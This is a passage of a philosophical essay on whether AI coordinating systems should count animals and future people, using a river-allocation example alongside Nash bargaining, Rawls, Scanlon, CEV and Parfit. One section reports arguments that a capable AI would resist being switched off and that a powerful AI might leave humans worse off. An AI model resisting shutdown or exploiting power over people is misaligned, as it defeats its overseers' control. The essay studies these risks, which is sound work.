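Nash derived his rule from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) sets them out. One is that the order in which the parties are listed must make no difference. Another is that removing options the rule didn't choose must not change the choice. A further condition matters most for silent parties, which is that changing the scale on which one party's welfare is measured must not change the result. (Nash's full proof also assumes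 that the parties can agree to lotteries between options, which the river case doesn't allow, but the product has this last property anyway.)

If a biologist decides that the fish figures are a hundred times too large, the fish's gain from low draw falls from 2 to 0.02 and the product from 20 to 0.2, but low draw is still the only option that benefits everyone. Rescaling also leaves the choice unchanged when several options remain. If the town's figures are ten times larger, the products for the farmers and the town become 480, 300 and 50, and high draw still has the largest. Rescaling one party's welfare multiplies every product by the same number, so their order stays the same. A coordinating system could therefore include fish without the conversion rate it would need to add their welfare to that of others.

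Nash's rule, however, can't take account of how much more one party has at stake than another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents divide a pie. One values every slice equally. The other is risk-averse and cares most about the first few bites, so its welfare is the square root of its share. The rule gives two-thirds of the pie to the first agent and one-third to the second, because an agent that is desperate to avoid getting nothing will settle for less.

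Another bargaining rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, compares each party's gain with the most it could have gained. It gives the risk-averse agent slightly more, about 38% of the pie. It still picks high draw for the farmers and the town, which gives the farmers their best possible gain and the town four-fifths of its own. Once future residents are included, every rule that requires all parties to gain must pick low draw, so in this case at least, the choice of rule matters less than the choice of parties.

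The number of seats can also change the result even when nobody's welfare has changed. Suppose the town demands four seats, one for each district, and each district has the same figures the town had before. The product for high draw is now 12 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 3,072 and for medium draw 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,750, so medium draw wins. A designer who wants to include fish would have to decide whether they get one seat, one for each species or one for each fish.

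Including too many parties would prevent any deal. If a proxy represented algae that thrive in warm, shallow water, it would refuse the low-draw option. No option would then benefit everyone, so the present arrangement would continue. Someone like Taylor, who thinks all living things count, might want to include the algae, while Singer would not. Nash's rule avoids comparing the welfare of different species, but the designer still needs a theory of moral standing to decide which species take part.

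### Starting rights and the ability to pay

Every calculation so far has assumed that the present arrangement continues if there is no deal. Suppose instead that the law entitles the farmers to high draw. They would lose 6 by moving to medium draw and 11 by moving to low, so they would refuse both. High draw would continue even if the future residents and the fish had excellent proxies.

Payments might persuade the farmers to change their minds. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Coase argued that parties who can bargain at no cost and pay each other will reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the legal right at the start, though the right determines who pays whom. We can see how this works in the river case by allowing compensation, assuming that a unit of welfare is worth the same amount of money to everyone, and leaving out the fish.

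| Who holds the right | Cost to them of moving to medium draw | Value to others of the move | Result if everyone can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers, to high draw | 6 | 7 to future residents, 1 to the town | Others pay the farmers between 6 and 8 |
| Future residents, to low draw | 3 | 5 to farmers | Farmers pay them between 3 and 5 |

Both rows end in medium draw, as Coase's result predicts. But the future residents can't pay, because they don't exist yet. If the farmers hold the right, the town would offer them at most 1 to give up something worth 6, so high draw continues. If the future residents hold it, and a trust can accept money on their behalf, the farmers pay the trust to allow medium draw. When one side can't pay, who holds the right at the start determines how much water people take from the river, as well as who ends up richer.

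Krier recognises that who holds which rights at the start matters even among people who can pay. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute for a low price because he needs the cash. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Krier calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries, which democratic politics could change where necessary. For people who can't afford a good AI agent, he suggests public funding on the model of public defenders.

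This proposal is sensible for people who can vote and go to court. But animals took no part in making those laws, which mostly treat them as property, and people not yet born who will live by the river in 75 years have had no vote on its water rights. Voters could give animals rights or set up a trust for later generations, but only if they cared enough to do so.

Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, also hopes that AI will make bargaining easier, but accepts that Coase's theorem doesn't guarantee fairness. In one example, Alice starts with 2 units of resources, Bob starts with 1, and everyone's resources double each year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but within a year Bob has as much as she started with, which may be acceptable if growth continues. But a party that starts with nothing will still have nothing after any number of doublings. Ammann's coalitions would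 also consist of actors who understand their own interests and can bargain efficiently, so animals could not be members.

### AI systems that could bargain

Some AI systems may one day be able to bargain for themselves. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should help them do so to keep humans safe. They consider a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's. People would want to switch it off, and it would have reason to resist because it couldn't achieve its goals once off. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

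Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection people have given some animals. They conclude that it would have little effect, because people could not credibly promise to respect the right as the systems grew more capable, and whatever one side gained from it, the other would lose. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might provide the cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Both sides would gain from each exchange, and the prospect of further trade would give them a reason not to fight.

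Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't require an AI system to feel anything. A procedure that admitted parties based on what they could trade might include a machine with no experiences and exclude a cow in pain. Salib and Goldstein are explaining which rights would keep the peace, and don't claim that the machine matters more than the cow. But their argument also shows why bargaining gives the cow little protection, because people have to give something up to treat her well, and she can neither reward them for it nor threaten them if they stop.

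Humans could end up in the cow's position. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Mohseni (2026) examines that case in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed (its disagreement point). For the weaker side, that may be worse than what it had before the two sides met, because the stronger side could take land or energy. The weaker side may therefore accept a peaceful deal and still be worse off than if the stronger side had never existed.

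In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose the AI's technology makes people twice as productive with the resources they keep. They would then need half of the stock to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people, and has nothing to fear from them, will give them more than half only if it would otherwise lose more than half of its output. This could happen if it depends on human workers and infrastructure. An AI that can do without people entirely has no such reason to share, however much wealth it produces. People can then keep their former standard of living only if they can impose large enough losses on the AI, or if it cares enough about them.

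The fish in the river case are already in this situation. The farmers lose nothing if the fish die, and the fish can't retaliate. Gauthier saw that parties might gain an advantage by harming each other before they bargain, and he ruled out improving one's own position by worsening the other party's. But he applied this rule only between people who have something to gain from cooperation, so it would not stop the farmers from draining the river.

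### Contracts that conceal power

John Rawls wanted a contract in which nobody could use wealth or power to get better terms. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes an "original position" in which people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their class, talents, values or generation. Someone who may turn out to be either a farmer using a river now or a person living beside it in 75 years has good reason to reject taking large amounts of water from it.

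Future generations still gave Rawls trouble. The people behind his veil of ignorance all belong to one generation, although they don't know which. Nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved for them, so if they care only about themselves, they will save nothing for later generations. In 1971, Rawls solved this by assuming that they care about their descendants, which gave them a concern for others that he had otherwise left out. He later replaced this assumption with a better answer, requiring them to choose a savings rate that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

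The resulting "just savings principle" requires each generation to leave the next what it needs to establish and maintain just institutions. Once these are secure, a society need not keep making its descendants richer. High draw would break the principle if the later town needed the river to maintain such institutions, but we can't tell from the loss of 8 in the table whether it would.

Rawls did not extend the contract to animals. He thought people owe justice to those who can form a view of their own good and develop a sense of justice, and he included infants because they will normally acquire these abilities. He also thought cruelty to animals is wrong and their capacity for pleasure and pain calls for compassion, but he placed these duties outside his theory. The fish in the river might benefit from the farmers' compassion, but nobody behind the veil would have to consider what life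 is like for them.

In work from the late 1990s, the Welsh philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that Rawls's veil should also hide species. Rawls hid wealth and talent because nobody deserves to be born with them, and nobody deserves to be born human or rational either. Contractors who might turn out to be cows would surely refuse to permit factory farming. In the river case, they would probably choose low draw, the only option that leaves neither the people nor the fish worse off.

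Contractors behind a veil of ignorance can choose rules as if they might turn out to be cows. It is not a serious problem that nobody could really have been a cow, because the veil is only an aid to impartial thinking. A man can ask what rules he would want if he were a woman without supposing that he might really have been one. Nor is it a serious problem that a cow could not reason about principles. The contractors need to reason while they choose, but they need not assume that they will be able to reason afterwards.

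A harder problem is deciding which other beings the contractors might turn out to be. If they could be algae, they would have to protect algae. If they were equally likely to be any individual animal, they would almost certainly be insects and might choose principles mainly for insects. Rowlands can reply that it makes sense to worry only about becoming a being that can feel, but that relies on the sentience theory. The veil can help work out fair treatment for sentient beings only after another argument has established that they are the ones who count.

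In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon sets out a contract theory without a veil of ignorance. He argues that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. He weighs objections person against person, so many small benefits to different people don't simply add up to defeat one person's serious complaint. Scanlon considers extending this to animals by imagining trustees who object on their behalf. A trustee for the fish could reject a principle that permits high draw because of what it would do to each fish. He also considers the possibility that cruelty to animals is wrong in a broader sense that his theory doesn't cover.

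The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* explain why some contract theorists object to appointing trustees for animals. If rational agents must reach agreement without already believing that animals have moral standing, they will not agree to give animals basic rights. Someone who appoints a trustee for a fish but not for a car has already decided that the fish has standing, and that decision needs a justification from outside the contract. The appointment may still be right, and most people would happily appoint a trustee for a baby.

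In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that the whole social contract tradition wrongly merges two questions, who chooses the principles of justice and whom the principles are for. Because only rational adults can negotiate, contract theorists assume that the principles are primarily for rational adults. Everyone else must wait or depend on charity. She criticises Rawls in particular for keeping the older idea that justice arises among people of roughly equal power who cooperate for mutual advantage. She argues that this makes it hard for him to deal properly with severely disabled people, poor countries and animals.

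Nussbaum would begin with what each kind of creature needs to live well, such as health, free movement and the company of others, and treat these needs as claims of justice. An animal need not offer anything in return. This removes Gauthier's barrier, but a coordinating system would then also have to decide what a good life for a trout consists of, and what to do when a heron can live well only by eating trout. Nussbaum's list of needs also doesn't determine how much water the farmers may take when their needs conflict with the trout's.

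### The fair treatment of claims

Contract theory has considerably influenced proposals for aligning AI with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and that theorists need not first discover which moral principles are true. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) bases the authority of such principles on fair and impartial agreement between suitably placed "rational actors". Taken literally, that phrase would exclude the fish for lacking rationality, as Kant did.

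Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two common goals, making AI follow human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither goal provides enough guidance when a system serves many parties in different settings, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's actions to those it affects. They propose that developers align AI with principles produced by fair processes.

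This approach is more inclusive than following a user's instructions. A farmer's AI agent would have to consider the town even if the farmer never mentioned it. In his outline for a 2025 talk, Gabriel again refers to all those affected by AI systems, but he connects the need for justification with societies in which people hold different beliefs about value. Fish have no such beliefs. If the affected party must be able to accept a justification, the fish receive none, but they might have a strong claim if a trustee can receive it for them.

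Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that the approach of Levine and colleagues would work better if it centred on impartial deliberation. This would help parties with little bargaining power. In the river case, an impartial deliberator would not give the farmers more water merely because they could refuse to cooperate, and could reject high draw on behalf of the future residents, who have nothing to trade. The same reasoning would protect the fish only if the deliberator already accepted that harm to a fish is a reason to object.

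## Relying on human concern, or counting others directly

If the farmers and townspeople in the river case care about the fish, a coordinating system that counts only people will still give the fish some protection. This is indirect inclusion, in which a party's interests count only as far as the included parties care about them. Under direct inclusion, the designer enters the party's own interests into the procedure, whether or not anyone else cares.

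The computer scientist Stuart Russell has defended the indirect approach. As Moret reports in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Russell argued in 2019 that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that a superintelligent AI would act on those preferences with more foresight than people do. Russell also thought it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares about animals directly, because it would care about them more than people do.

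Setting aside the future residents in the river case, suppose the farmers and the town together value each unit of fish welfare at c units of their own welfare.

| Option | Farmers and town | Fish | Total, with concern for fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| High draw | 16 | −40 | 16 − 40c |
| Medium draw | 11 | −8 | 11 − 8c |
| Low draw | 6 | +2 | 6 + 2c |

Medium draw beats high draw only if 32c is more than 5, so c must exceed about 0.16. Low draw beats medium only if c exceeds 0.5. At 0.15, high draw wins 10 to 9.8, and the fish lose 40. If a popular television series about river life then raised c to 0.2, medium draw would win 9.4 to 8, although nothing about the fish had changed.

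On Russell's view, an AI would be overriding the people it serves if it gave the fish more weight than those people do. Singer or Korsgaard would reply that the people may be wrong about how much the fish matter.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The people's indifference might come partly from ignorance. A farmer who thinks that fish feel nothing might change her mind if she studied them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a superintelligence to correct for mistakes like this. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred decides to take A, but he wants the diamond, so Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is to have B.

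Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone. The AI would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would leave the killing out of its estimate of what Fred would want.

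The AI would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to consider how strong and settled a wish is, as well as how many people share it, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Both features could help animals. Yudkowsky later expanded the proposal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which argues that a vegan would not need to seize control of the procedure to protect animals. Once a superintelligence exists, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to stop it.

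The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the procedure starts from. In CEV this is all living humans, though they could later change the rules. Yudkowsky mentions that a majority of extrapolated volitions might extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and he lists caging them among the practices that people may one day regard as crimes.

He also saw how it could go wrong. If only 20% of people cared about fairness, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create "innocent sentients" and torture them, since those voters would lose nothing by allowing it. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but still refused to forbid it in advance, because he thought programmers who fix the outcome have in effect taken over the world. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the result and stop the AI but could not edit its plans.

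Arbital later added more safeguards. The project's contributors would have their own extrapolated vote on whether to accept the result. If they rejected it, the AI would run the procedure again without any extrapolated mind that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare. This would protect artificial people if the contributors cared about them. Humans already have almost unchecked power over farmed animals, so if "others" included hens, the AI might have to remove a large part of humanity from the base.

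### Why the base contains only living humans

Arbital gives three replies to people who ask why CEV leaves out other mammals:

1. Including them could build in a mistake. If people ought to care about mammals, reflection will lead them to do so and the AI will act accordingly. If reflection would lead them to the opposite view, a designer who had included mammals from the start would have made the error permanent.
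2. Extrapolated animals might want things that people would regret. They might outvote humans, for example, and choose to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals.
3. Some people don't care about animals, and the programmers have no special reason to side with those who do. People who want to protect animals should spend part of their own influence on it.

Exclusion can be permanent too, which the argument about mistakes overlooks. If people would not come to care about mammals however long they reflected, the procedure would never include mammals. Arbital answers that in this case including them "wasn't right". This relies on Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, in which what is right, for any speaker, is what that speaker would want after ideal reflection. But the theory refers to each speaker, not to humanity as a whole. Arbital describes a case where 90% of people would,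 even after reflection, accept a world where they could hurt artificial people, and it allows that the other 10% could regard that verdict as wrong. A minority who cared about cows could likewise regard a verdict that ignored cows as wrong.

Arbital also admits that the arguments from possible error and from strange wishes would justify excluding most humans. The builders could extrapolate only their own volitions, reasoning that these would include everyone else if that were a good idea, and that everyone else might want something horrible. So the case for including all humans but no animals in the base depends on the argument about influence. Animals do not fund the project, cannot block it, and will not get angry if the builders leave them out. This argument is close to Gauthier's reasoning about mutual advantage, and by the same logic it should exclude powerless humans as well.

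Yudkowsky would include small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, and Arbital gives several reasons for doing so. Ignoring living people because they are powerless seems like something a "jerk" would do. These people will also live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence if they were left out. Finally, "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary.

Most of these reasons apply to animals too. A dog that is alive when the AI starts will also live in the world it shapes. The dog's owner may well take offence at its exclusion, whereas an uncontacted tribe has no relatives who know about the project. Moret points out that people in the past might have felt comfortable leaving out many powerless humans, so our sense of which exclusions would make us jerks may be unreliable. A human base is simpler, since identifying living humans is easier than agreeing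 on which animals can feel. Moret replies that extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that makes it better.

A simple boundary is still useful if it stops people from fighting over the AI. A comment on Arbital's page questions whether this one would. Some people would want equal weight for every living person, while others would include every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, or the people who would have been born in future generations. The rich might want weight in proportion to their present influence. The commenter doesn't think any of these options is obvious enough to end the argument. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it would also make sense to give more weight to those who can cause trouble, such as investors and regulators, but Arbital's page proposes equal weight for everyone.

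### Including every sentient being

Moret proposes "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition", under which an AI would act on what all present and future sentient beings would agree on wanting if they had much longer to think, under better conditions. The AI would work this out in models, for animals as for humans, so it would not alter any animal's brain. It would extrapolate the wishes of anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and would include new beings when they came into existence.

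Moret defends this by comparing CEV with two narrower versions, one that extrapolates only the values of men and one that extrapolates only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Men might, after enough reflection, care about women's interests as much as their own. Almost nobody would accept the men-only version on that basis, because women would suffer if the prediction were wrong. Animals face the same risk under CEV because it extrapolates only human values.

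Moret thinks the risk to animals is greater. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and most animals are neither. People also keep animals in factory farms and kill almost all of them before adulthood, largely because they like the taste of meat. If men had treated women this way, we would have less confidence in what men would want for women after reflection.

The comparison works as an argument against leaving animals' interests to human goodwill, even though a woman has her own opinions about how society should work and a hen doesn't. That difference might be a reason to give only the woman a vote, but it doesn't make the hen any safer. The comparison may still leave open whether animals need anything like a vote.

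Moret's other main argument concerns suffering on an astronomical scale. People who settled other planets might fill them with wild animals because they love nature, and many wild animals may have lives that contain more suffering than pleasure. An AI might create huge numbers of small programs that can suffer, because suffering proved useful for controlling their behaviour, as it did in evolution. It might also run detailed simulations of history, including factory farms. Non-humans would be the most likely victims. Digital minds are easy to copy, wild animals reproduce without anyone's help, and it can be hard to tell whether either is in pain. Humans in the same position would complain, resist and try to escape.

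Under CEV, only the people who cared about these beings would object. Moret's version would also count the victims' own wishes once they existed. There would be an enormous number of victims, so Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly stop the suffering.

Arbital's prediction that a determined minority could protect animals depends on nobody else having much to lose. That is plausible for meat, if a superintelligence could make a perfect substitute. In the river case, if cheap desalination gave the farmers the same benefit under every option, any concern for the fish would be enough to secure low draw. But people who love wilderness would have something to lose if others asked them not to spread it, and an AI might find suffering programs useful. Concern for others is most reliable when acting on it requires little sacrifice, and in most of Moret's examples it might require a lot.

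### Animals as voters

One objection is that predators would use their influence to demand more killing. Moret replies that their prey would be counted too, and that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have. This is a good answer to the worry about mass suffering, but it doesn't show that humans would keep much control over anything else. Animals vastly outnumber people, and their extrapolated wishes might converge on turning most cities into forest.

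Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, but notes that people don't know the content of their own extrapolated volitions either. But many people wish to be wiser or kinder, which gives the extrapolation a direction. As far as anyone can tell, a squirrel has no such wish, so the designer would have to choose a direction for it. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with human infants. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only what it found there might turn the child into what he called a "super-infant".

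A designer can avoid this difficulty by counting the squirrel's interests, such as food and freedom from pain, without trying to extrapolate its views.

Moret also considers the objection that his version is undemocratic, since most people would probably vote against it. He replies that democracy should give a say to everyone a decision affects, including animals. The reply is fair, but someone who thinks democracy is a way for people to govern one another will not accept the principle in that form.

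Moret's own doubts are more serious. An AI that valued digital minds might create many of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. A programming error might make the AI do the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. People who preferred the human-only version might react so strongly against Moret's that animals ended up worse off. He concludes that it is unclear which version developers should try to build. These doubts weaken the argument from astronomical suffering in particular, because that argument relies on a small chance of enormous harm, and trying to build his version would carry one too. Moret doesn't estimate either chance, but the comparison with a men-only CEV doesn't depend on them.

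### Malicious preferences

Even among humans, a procedure that counts everyone's wishes must deal with people who want to hurt others. Arbital suggests that CEV could settle disagreements through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which delegates for different views bargain in an imaginary parliament. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery gives each of them an equal chance of becoming dictator.

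Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objects to this arrangement, and Yudkowsky added a summary of the objection to Arbital in 2023. Imagine that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would each choose heaven for all, an ordinary person's prospects in the lottery are

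0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore give up all their resources to avoid the lottery, and the malicious 1% could take the entire future. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point.

Animals would be in an even worse position. If someone in the base wanted to torment animals, only people who cared about animals would have a reason to bargain with him, and they would have to give up something of their own to make him stop.

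Cederborg suggests giving each individual meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. A designer could extend this to animals, so that a hen's proxy had a say over what people want to do to hens and no say over anything else. That would deal with the sadist without any risk of animals controlling the overall outcome. It would do little for the fish in the river, though, because the farmers want water and their preference doesn't refer to the fish. Much of the harm that people do to wild animals is a side effect of this kind.

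### Counting the fish twice

A designer who includes the fish directly must decide what to do with the human concern that previously protected them. Suppose she counts each unit of fish welfare as 0.4 of a human unit. With the farmers and the town included, high draw scores 0, medium 7.8 and low 6.8, so medium draw wins. If the system also adds people's concern for the fish, at a c of 0.2, it counts the harm twice, once for the fish and once for the people who sympathise with them. Each unit of fish welfare then counts for 0.6 in total. Medium draw falls to 6.2 and low draw rises to 7.2, so low draw wins and the farmers lose most of their water.

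The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described this problem among humans in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts these non-swimmers' wishes, swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own.

Double counting also brings back the favouritism that direct inclusion is meant to remove. If the river contained lampreys, which most people find repulsive, c might be zero. A lamprey would then get less protection than a trout that could suffer just as much, simply because of its looks. If people actively hated lampreys, c would be negative and would cancel part of the weight the designer had given the animals.

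Dropping c once the fish have a weight of their own would remove too much. A resident who likes to watch trout from the bridge loses something when they die, and the system should count her loss just as it counts the farmers' income. But if she wants the trout to live for their own sake, she is making a claim on their behalf, which the system has already included in the fish's own weight. Many people have both feelings, so an AI agent that asks its user only how much she would give up to save the trout will get one figure that combines them.

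The problem is smaller if everyone has a limited amount of influence, as in Arbital's parliament. Someone who uses votes on fish has fewer left for other things. If the fish had votes of their own, she could use hers elsewhere. In Moret's version, the extrapolated volitions would reflect knowledge of how the system works and could adjust in this way. A simple sum of what everyone wants has no such limit, so the designer would have to separate the two kinds of concern herself.

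### How far to trust human concern

Even people who care very little about animals might do a great deal for them if they could act together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. They value their own simulations a thousand times as much, so each person acting alone will choose simulations. But if they all agree to create the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it and ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards. Forethought calls such goods moral public goods, because many people want them for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. One of its examples is an end to factory farming.

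The river case works the same way. Suppose the farmers and the town make up 1,000 households, and each values a unit of fish welfare at only 0.0002. Moving from high to medium draw saves the fish 32 units, which is worth 0.0064 to each household and 6.4 to all of them together. The people lose 5 in total, so no household would accept the whole loss alone. If they shared it equally, each would give up 0.005 for a benefit it values at 0.0064.

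Each household would do better still if the others paid. Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even with very advanced technology. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring, so that they could avoid paying. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and keeping governments that can tax everyone to fund goods they vote for. A coordinating system that adds up everyone's concern, as in the table, would have a similar effect, because no household could refuse to contribute.

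Forethought cautions that many people seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If they continue to do this, coordination will not increase what they spend on animals. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group whose values are closer to their own, as a nationalist would with other nationalists.

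What people agree on matters most. Forethought warns that humans might fund societies of happy humans even if other kinds of mind could get more joy from the same resources. They might also agree to leave large parts of space as nature preserves, which Forethought uses as an example of something with no value. If Moret is right about the lives of wild animals, preserves that contained them could be much worse than that. The people by the river might all care about clear water and the return of the salmon, but hardly at all about what happens to each fish.

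These proposals also assume an AI that works out what people would want after long reflection, and nobody knows how to build one. Developers now rely heavily on people's ratings of a model's answers, along with written principles. Someone who asks for a chicken recipe may rate an assistant poorly if it brings up how the chicken lived. Enough ratings like that would train a model not to mention the chicken's life, even if most users would, on reflection, want chickens to have better lives. If a coordinating system learned from such ratings how much people care about fish, it could easily arrive at 0.15 when people's considered answer was 0.2, and the farmers would get their high draw.

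## People who do not yet exist

The fish are alive when the system decides how much water people may take, but most of the people who will live beside the river in 75 years are not. The decision will affect which of them are born and perhaps how many. Some people will exist whatever the system decides, including everyone alive now, and a baby born in the town this year may still live there at 75. Others will be born only under one plan, because high draw will lead to a different set of people than medium draw. One plan may also lead to more births than another, in which case some people would exist under that plan and nobody would take their place under the plan with fewer births.

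If a plan leaves a baby born today with a ruined river when she is 75, it harms her in the ordinary sense. It is much harder to say whether the plan harms people who would never have existed without it.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the river case it arises in these steps:

1. Each plan changes daily life in the valley. High draw creates more farm work, for example, so workers move in, and some of them marry local people who would otherwise have married someone else.
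2. Even couples who would have met under any plan conceive at different times. A different sperm cell then usually fertilises the egg, and a different child is born.
3. These differences spread. After 75 years, almost nobody born since the decision under high draw would have been born under medium draw.
4. Ana is one of the residents born under high draw. The river is low and dirty, so her life is worse than the lives people would have had there under medium draw, but it is still well worth living.
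5. If the system had chosen medium draw, Ana would never have existed. High draw has therefore not made her worse off.
6. If a decision can be wrong only by making somebody worse off, high draw does no wrong to Ana or to others like her.

The −8 in the table is still correct, but it compares two different sets of people, so almost none of it is a loss to any particular person. A system that counts only losses to particular people must leave it out. The totals then return to 16, 11 and 6, and high draw wins. Counting the harm to today's babies, who will exist under every plan, makes little difference, because medium draw would win only if more than five-sevenths of the harm fell on such people.

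In Parfit's example, a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more, but the people who live in the bad centuries would not have existed if the community had conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same reasoning to historic injustices. Many people alive today would not have been born without slavery or the Holocaust, so it is hard to say that these crimes made them worse off.

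David Boonin accepts the conclusion and thinks such choices are permissible when the resulting lives are worth living. In his view, people condemn them out of habit, because low welfare is usually a sign that someone has made someone else worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have clearly distinguished the two since Parfit and still think it wrong to use up the resources.

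Melinda Roberts thinks the argument mishandles probability. Before the system decides, Ana's chance of being born is tiny under every plan, because it depends on one particular sperm cell out of hundreds of millions. If her chance is about equally small under high and medium draw, and her life would go better under medium, medium draw offers her the better prospect. This answer suits a coordinating system, which has to choose before anyone knows who will be born. But it treats a chance of existing as something that can be good for Ana. This implies that a plan that doubled the number of births would improve every possible person's prospects, which many people would find hard to accept.

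### The no-difference view

Parfit gave up the idea that a bad choice must be bad for someone. He imagined a health service that can afford only one of two medical programmes. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treats it. The other tests women before they conceive, and advises those with a temporary condition to wait two months. Each programme would result in 1,000 children a year without the disability instead of 1,000 with it. Only the first benefits any particular child, because a woman who waits has a different child. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He concluded that it makes no moral difference whether the people who are worse off under a bad choice would have existed without it. Philosophers call this the no-difference view.

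On this view, all that matters is how well off the valley's residents will be, whoever they are. A coordinating system that follows it therefore gives the future column full weight, and medium draw wins again by 10 to 8.

However, the view cannot explain what anybody did to Ana. It also raises the question of whether a system that considers how much welfare there is, and not whose it is, has a reason to create extra people as well as to improve the lives of those who will exist anyway. Parfit at first avoided this question by limiting his claim to cases in which the same number of people live under each option.

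### Wronging without harming

Some philosophers say that high draw wrongs Ana herself, even though it leaves her no worse off. In James Woodward's example, an airline ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life but still violates his right not to be discriminated against. Gregory Kavka imagines a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child would not have existed without the contract, and its life is only just worth living. Most people would say the couple have wronged the child, and a right not to be born into slavery explains why.

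Parfit objected that people can waive their rights. If Ana is glad to be alive and knows that only high draw made her life possible, she might well waive any right to a healthier river. A surgeon who opens the chest of an unconscious patient to save his life relies on similar reasoning. Another objection concerns a couple who are already slaves. Any child of theirs will be born a slave, but few people would say that they wrong the child by having it. Perhaps Kavka's couple are guilty because they exploit their child for money. That explanation would also fit the farmers, who gain from the water that the later residents lack.

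The economist Wilfred Beckerman and the political philosopher Hillel Steiner deny that future people have rights now. Beckerman argues that a person who does not exist cannot have anything, including a right. He still thought people should take the interests of future generations into account, but as a moral obligation, not a matter of justice. Steiner holds that a right gives its holder the power to enforce a duty or release someone from it, and a person born after the people who would owe the duty have died can do neither.

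Beckerman's point about timing is less damaging than it looks, because an act can violate rights that a person acquires only later. Someone who leaves broken glass in a wood may injure a child who is born long afterwards but has rights by the time she steps on it. Steiner can reply that nobody could have demanded the removal of the glass on her behalf, but his theory also denies rights to infants, since they cannot release anyone from a duty. Ana's case is more complicated because high draw, unlike the glass, affects who is born. Anyone who says that high draw violates her rights must therefore answer Parfit as well as Beckerman.

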